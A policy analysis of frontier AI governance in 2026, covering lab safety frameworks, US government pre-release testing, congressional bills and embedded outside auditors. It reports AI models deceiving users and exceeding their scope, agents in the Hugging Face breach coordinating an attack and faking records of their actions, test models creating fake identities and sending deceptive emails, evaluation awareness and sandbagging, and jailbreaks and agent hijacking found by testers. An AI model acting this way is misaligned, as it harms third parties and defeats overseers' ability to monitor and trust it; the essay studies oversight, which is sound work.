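The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from December 2023, allowed the release only of models with "medium" risk or less. In April 2025 the company announced that it might release "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because OpenAI used to rate a model's risk after applying safeguards, and now rates its capability first and then assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. But the new version also removed the "low" and "medium" levels, so the threshold for release became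 a judgement about whether safeguards suffice.

A clause about competitors is more worrying because it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are better than none, but the least careful developer could still set the standard for the rest. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and several careful companies with this clause scored 8. One rival at 2 would allow each of them to fall to 3, provided each could argue that the danger already existed.

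Anthropic's policy began as a stronger promise. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains the original hope that a company bound by such a promise would hurry to build the safeguards because it could not proceed without them.

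Anthropic changed its safety framework gradually and keeps a public log of the changes (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 the company admitted several lapses, including finishing a round of tests three days late and leaving basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability out of some tests. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. On 10 February 2026 it reported that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold for automating AI research.

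Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause, but the policy no longer requires it to.

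The difference between the two lists can be large. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those it already uses for simpler weapons, applied to more kinds of request. It thinks the industry should go further and show that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to bypass a model's safeguards or steal its weights. Anthropic is unusually frank in publishing both the precautions it believes are necessary and the weaker ones it is prepared to guarantee.

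In return, Anthropic now publishes a safety roadmap and publicly grades its progress toward the goals in it, though it says these are "not hard commitments". It also publishes risk reports on its models, and since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to request outside review of them. Anthropic also promises to do more if it can be confident that its rivals will do the same, whereas OpenAI's clause lets OpenAI do less if a rival is careless.

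*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reaches a mixed verdict. It favors an honest account of a company's limits over promises the company would break, and it welcomes the new reports, though they rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments and offer nothing in return. This seems the right concern, because any developer can make Anthropic's argument, including those that never intended to pause.

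### Whether a framework has stopped anything

The best evidence that frameworks affect conduct comes from OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models meant for release. The company's largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", which a company in a race would not accept lightly.

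The framework was not the only cause of the two-week halt, which came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The embarrassment alone might have been enough to prompt it. The restrictions that followed the warning about Astra are easier to attribute to the framework, because they applied to a category that OpenAI had defined long before any model reached it.

OpenAI's compliance with its own rule is also debatable. The framework requires the company to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it had not yet done so, and it had paused some work on Astra while continuing other work under the new controls. OpenAI could argue that it had not formally found Astra to be Critical, and that its new controls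 provided the missing standard. It may be right, but the company wrote the rule, defined the standard and judged whether it had met it.

Frameworks also offer little protection when a company underestimates its own model, because they apply their strictest precautions to the models that the company already believes to be dangerous. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face incident because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

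OpenAI now monitors far more of its training and testing, which takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the monitored models. This is one of the few published figures for the resources a safeguard requires, and it suggests that acting on a framework takes much more than writing one. For companies that already had frameworks, the paperwork under SB 53 is probably a small expense by comparison.

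Whether OpenAI has kept the staff to carry out its framework is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

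OpenAI tested a nearly finished model and held it back, which is real evidence about its conduct but weaker evidence about the effect of frameworks. The Preparedness Framework lists following instructions and showing little sign of deception among the claims that can support a release, but it sets no threshold for either, so OpenAI could have decided that GPT-6.1 Astra was good enough. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because business customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, which made the delay cheaper. A harder test would be a model that customers want badly, that is dangerous mainly to other people, and that a rival is about to match.

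### Whether disclosure is enough

ARI's objection that SB 53 creates no duty to mitigate a disclosed risk also applies to voluntary frameworks whose promises are loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review of the 2025 version, praises its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues similarly conclude that frameworks across the industry are better suited to helping companies improve their own practices than to letting outsiders hold them to account.

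Supporters of SB 53 reply that the law is deliberately narrow because, as Singer and colleagues point out, the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Their case is strengthened by how quickly tests go out of date. If California had written ExploitBench into law as the test for dangerous cyber capability, the state could not have used it to distinguish Astra, which got a perfect score, from any stronger model.

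But this is an argument against fixing the tests in a statute, and the critics can accept it. A law could leave the choice of tests to companies and still require them to state how much risk they accept, show evidence that a model stays below that level, and withhold the model if they cannot. The EU's Code comes closer to this than SB 53 does.

Anthropic wants a flexible, light federal law that applies only to the largest developers and explicitly prohibits them from lying about following their frameworks. Such a ban is worth having, and California's SB 53 already includes a version of it. But it deters a company only if someone outside can discover the lie, and SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors without requiring them to use any.

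## Government testing and approval before release

OpenAI's own staff tested Astra, and its own leaders judged the results. Government testers can give a second opinion, and officials with the power to approve releases can act on it. The United States and Britain test frontier models before release, with the developers' consent. Some members of Congress want to make the American tests compulsory and let officials block a model's release.

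### The American process

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June. The White House had scrapped a tougher draft in May, which proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The process that survived has four steps:

1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold on it.
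2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attacks.

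Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum. It also contains no rule for what happens if officials find something alarming.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model could reach OpenAI's strictest category for biological weapons and still fall outside the order. The order gives no named role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already tested frontier models. It mentions only CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as one of several bodies to consult.

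The White House finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on it, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. Officials asked companies for models as close to release as possible. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employee access.

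The framework leaves out open-weight models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer for testing anyway, but the exclusion makes little sense for American ones. A company cannot recall weights it has published, so testing after release would come too late to change anything.

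The NSA's double role is another weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE check the assessments, because they have secure facilities and take no money from developers. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since early access to the strongest models is valuable and nobody outside the process knows how a company qualifies.

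### Whether developers can refuse

Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

Thierer's best evidence is the government's treatment of Anthropic in June. The government put the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with Anthropic on their security before they became available again (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the government as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced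 cyber capabilities. The disclaimer in the order would not prevent this from happening again, because it limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws.

The government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and Google announced on 21 July that it had given officials early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, even though the system is voluntary.

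Other critics think the process is too weak. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

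These complaints are compatible. A company that the administration is prepared to punish can hardly refuse to submit a model, while one in good standing may be able to submit late, or not at all, without the public finding out. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies that officials did not brief might have to decide whether to opt in without seeing the terms, and smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that look government-approved.

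### What the testers have found

CAISI's access to models predates the order. NIST made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of test results or include every frontier company. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also relies on developers' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes tests of more than 30 models since late 2023.

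The US government has reportedly asked developers to let it test new models before UK AISI does. If developers agree and keep their release dates, UK AISI will have less time to test. That would be a loss, because two teams with different methods find more flaws than one.

The best-documented successes concern safeguards. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Each looked harmless alone, but CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the AI itself, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the agent's computer during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the system but found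 the flaws by attacking the released version, so customers had the flawed product before the flaws were found.

In the same period, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one bypass that led the company to redesign its safeguards rather than fix only that flaw.

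These accounts come from the developers, who choose which flaws to publicise. They are still evidence that testing changed what developers did, because engineers fixed specific faults that the testers had shown them. UK AISI's trends report suggests that such work strengthens safeguards over time. The institute's experts broke one model's safeguards against biological misuse in about 10 minutes, but needed more than seven hours for another model released six months later. However, they found a general way around the safeguards of every system they tested, and the developers released those systems anyway.

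Evidence that government tests delay releases is weaker. The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is the clearest case of a government changing what a developer could offer, but officials used export controls on models that were already available. OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra after the company's own tests.

Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. The institute attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours and is now building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring.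 A government that tests dangerous models needs containment at least as good as the developers', which itself failed several times that summer.

### Why a pass may mean little

A short test can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of every 10,000, and testers have time for 5,000 tasks. The chance that they never see the behaviour is 0.9999^5000, or about 61 per cent. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, the behaviour will occur about 100 times daily. Testers can improve their chances by choosing tasks likely to reveal dangerous behaviour, but this helps only with dangers they have thought of.

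The problem is much worse when a model suspects that it is being tested. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts against its developer's intentions when it has the chance.

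Suspicion of being tested can make misbehaviour much harder to detect. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000, but only when it does not suspect a test. If it never suspected one, the chance of 5,000 tasks missing the misbehaviour would be less than 1 per cent. If it suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, only 200 of those tasks could reveal the misbehaviour, and the chance of missing it rises to 82 per cent. This is the worst case, because it assumes that suspicion always prevents the misbehaviour. A model can also suspect a test and behave as it would have anyway, and UK AISI's figure does not show how often suspicion changed what Mythos 5.2 did. But if testers cannot tell whether suspicion changed a model's behaviour, they cannot treat good behaviour as reassuring.

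Tests of ability, such as the NSA's benchmark, can understate what a model can do. To avoid restrictions, a model that recognised the test would have to score low on purpose. Even without such deliberate underperformance, the score can be too low if the testers have less computing power than a determined attacker, or less skill in getting the best out of the model.

The timing of a test matters as much as its method. A developer may use a model internally for months before it is ready for release, and the American framework reportedly favours models that are nearly finished. The limits on employees' access during the 30-day review might restrict internal use, but only at the end of that period. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face breach to early May, when agents in a test of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. OpenAI did not plan to release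 the model mainly responsible for the breach, so there was no release date from which to count back 30 days.

### The proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would replace the present arrangement with a statute. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations. They would also let the government block dangerous models, and would not override stronger state laws.

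Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three current proposals with a Republican sponsor. Anthropic has circulated a fourth proposal, which Politico published in October and Hashim (2026) criticised in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

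| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The federal government | The model is dangerous; there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, by withholding approval | The developer needs approval before any release |
| SAFE | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; it must also meet federal safety standards |
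| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | The department makes a detailed case that the model poses a risk |

The burden of proof probably matters more than who runs the tests, because tests for dangerous capabilities are often inconclusive. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Under a licensing law like MONITOR, a regulator could withhold approval until the company ruled that out. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge, and The Next Web's October report on the leak said the department would have had to show an imminent catastrophic risk. The same uncertain evidence would therefore keep the model off the market under a law like MONITOR but not under Anthropic's draft.

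Anthropic's draft would make the government's task harder still. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the court would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The department could also never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

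Officials used a power designed for exports to take two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, and a company in that position can reasonably want a judge to check the government's reasons. The judge could do so after a temporary order as well as before one. If the Commerce Secretary could halt a release at once but had to justify the halt to a judge within, say, two weeks, a mistaken order would delay the developer by two weeks, and a dangerous model would not be in use during the court's review. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

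SAFE addresses the timing problem best, because its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. ARI and allied groups made a similar request to the Senate in September, calling for government-set standards and independent examination before both kinds of deployment. MONITOR requires approval only for release, so a company could keep using a model internally without ever submitting it.

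All of these systems need capable testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a similar federal blueprint, notes that the requirement to pass a test is only as effective as CAISI's capacity, in staff and tools, to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes such a market, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that competing verifiers can adapt to the technology, unlike rules fixed in statute. SAFE avoids part of this objection because officials could update its standards.

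SAFE's main defect is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. At Epoch AI's central estimate of the rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 30-fold in that time. Until those provisions took effect, the Secretary could halt a model but would have no government evaluators inside the company to warn about it.

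Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new majorities at 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so this one would need some Republican votes there. It would also need the president's signature. When the new Congress meets in January, sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

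### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

Unlike the other two bills, SAFE would let CAISI require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models improve, or on what goes into building them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capabilities addresses the danger directly, but capabilities are hard to measure. A regulator using ExploitBench would see no further growth, because Astra already has a perfect score on it. The limit would also apply only after training, when the developer had already made the more capable model.

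Officials can check inputs more easily, but limiting them controls less of AI progress. If the compute in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year and training becomes ten times as efficient each year, the combined effect equals a 50-fold yearly increase in compute. If CAISI allowed compute only to double each year, the combined growth would still be 20-fold, and progress that now takes 12 months would take just under 16. The real slowdown might be greater, because researchers need compute for the experiments that improve efficiency. It might also be smaller, if AI systems did more of the research and found better methods using the same chips. The requirement for human oversight therefore matters, because it could slow the efficiency gains that a compute limit doesn't directly restrict.

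### What drug licensing shows

The United States has licensed medicines for most of a century, and researchers have measured the benefits of licensing and the delays it causes. The early system resembled Executive Order 14409 in one respect: under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected.

In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, which each time restarted the period after which approval was automatic. Doctors then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. More than 10,000 children were born with them worldwide, but only about 17 in the United States. Even those cases revealed a gap in the system, because the company had given the drug to doctors for testing before it was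 approved, and they gave it to some 20,000 Americans. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and made companies prove that a drug works.

The change made approval a real barrier. In *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development*, Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) followed 640 new treatments that had reached the last stage of trials. Of these, 54 per cent failed, most often because they did not work well enough. Safety problems accounted for 17 per cent of the failures. Companies pay for such trials largely because they cannot sell the drug without them.

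The 1962 law also seems to have reduced the number of new drugs. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that introductions fell from about 42 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. They had started to fall before 1962, so the law probably did not cause the whole drop.

Later evidence suggests that much of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more staff, in return for deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the years of life lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe was 56,000. This supports funding enough AI testers before a testing requirement takes effect.

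The deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so that figure is very uncertain, and FDA staff disputed the data. The finding is still a reason to worry about a 30-day window that closes whether or not the testers have finished.

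A licence for an AI model would certify much less than a drug approval does, because nobody has a test for AI models that is as reliable as a drug trial. A drug cannot detect that it is in a trial, and its effect on several thousand patients is a good guide to its effect on the next million. A year of review is also more tolerable for a drug, which may stay in use for decades, than for a frontier model, which may have a successor within months.

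A drug affects no one until someone takes it, so the FDA can protect most people by controlling trials and sales. An AI developer can use an unreleased model the day it finishes training, and can give it access to the company's computers and sometimes to the internet. An approval system copied from medicine would therefore have to start earlier, when the developer first uses the model.

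## Outside auditors and assessors inside companies

Outsiders have to work inside the company to catch problems before a model is ready for release. Amodei promised in September 2026 to let them into Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. Both companies had signed up assessors by mid-November, on very different terms. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires outside audits by law.

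### Three different jobs

People use the word "audit" for three jobs that need different access and support different conclusions.

| Job | What the assessor needs | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model | The model without its usual refusals, its written reasoning, computing power and time | The model can do at least this much, or sometimes behaves this badly |
| Check that a company follows its framework | Test records, computer logs, internal messages, interviews with staff | The company kept or broke a particular promise |
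| Judge whether the framework is adequate | All of the above, plus a view of how much risk is acceptable | The precautions are good enough, or they are not |

Testing is the oldest of the three. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams try their own methods on early versions of its models. Most such tests came shortly before release, which Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, thinks is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because that problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every internal use.

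An auditor may be able to check whether a company kept a promise without access to the model, provided the promise is precise enough. When OpenAI said in August that it had paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, an auditor could have tested the claim against records of which jobs ran on which machines. Interviews matter too, because records contain only what somebody chose to write down.

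A company can also pass this kind of audit with a framework that lets it release almost anything. Someone has to judge whether the framework itself is good enough, and the assessor has to decide what level of risk is acceptable because American law doesn't set one.

### The arrangements of late 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work with "employee-like access". The six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. The company can, however, require some redactions. Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, have less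 access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, named four assessors.

| Assessor | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Its findings, after any redactions Anthropic requires |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
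| METR, at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, subject to redactions and delays |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | Findings about released models only, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

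The assessors have much less than the employee-like access Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

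Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible groups, but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. The missing access matters more for checking whether a company keeps its promises than for testing a model, because an employee who thought the company was cutting corners would probably tell a colleague on Slack long before anyone wrote it in a safety document.

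Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. Under these terms the public would have learned nothing from Transluce about the internal model behind the Hugging Face breach. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the unredacted report, which is a useful safeguard if the committee is willing to act on it.

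All six companies in the White House accord of 29 September have promised to hire an auditor. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four broad points on internal controls and independent evaluation, with no announced means of enforcing them.

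The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies accepted those listed in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

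The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House describing the auditor's task as "to monitor model safety". That could mean any of the three jobs, so a company that wanted an easy audit could hire someone to run a few standard tests. The deadline may also require nothing new of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have done the most. OpenAI presents its November programme as fulfilling the accord, and Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's arrival.

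All of these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. A developer that dislikes its assessor's report can decline to renew the agreement, but Illinois's SB 315 would still require it to undergo an audit.

### What assessors have found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented case of an outsider correcting a company. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, and cited a survey on how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected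 Anthropic to revise it.

The review improved the argument, but METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model could not do research in key fields. METR's disagreement with the next report was more substantive. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

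Assessors have also found flaws that engineers could fix. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its own AI agents, and found what METR calls "several novel vulnerabilities".

Two other reports gave the public information for which it would otherwise have had to rely on the companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down, and it expected this to become easier within months.

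The second report concerned the Hugging Face breach. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published a 37-page account of it on 26 August, and that METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published a 91-page one the same day. The report by METR (2026) and Redwood covers how the agents cooperated through a message board, why some joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task, and how they faked records of their own actions. Engineers at other companies could use these details to look for the same behaviour in their own models.

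The companies' right to redact weakens some of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate aim, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

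### When the company chooses and pays

An auditor that wants a client to hire it again has a reason to be lenient. The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. A factory auditor with 100 equal clients loses 1 per cent of its business if an honest report drives one of them away. An AI auditor that worked equally for all six signatories of the accord would lose 17 per cent, and most auditors will have fewer clients than that.

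The clearest conflict of interest is at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that Accenture already uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more widely than any other customer. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better but neither exists yet.

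Refusing payment doesn't make an assessor fully independent. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, and METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Both still depend on the companies for future access. METR acknowledges the effect on its four-company study, in which it let participants withdraw silently, set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the critic Gyges (2026) also points to personal ties, writing that some METR staff are close to AI company employees and that METR's offices are in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

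Evidence of how much these incentives matter comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state already required heavily polluting plants to get an outside audit every year, and each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year randomised trial of a different system. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old rules and made four changes for the other 233:

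1. Plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The technicians also took readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the technicians found that 59 per cent did. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, which honest mistakes would not produce.

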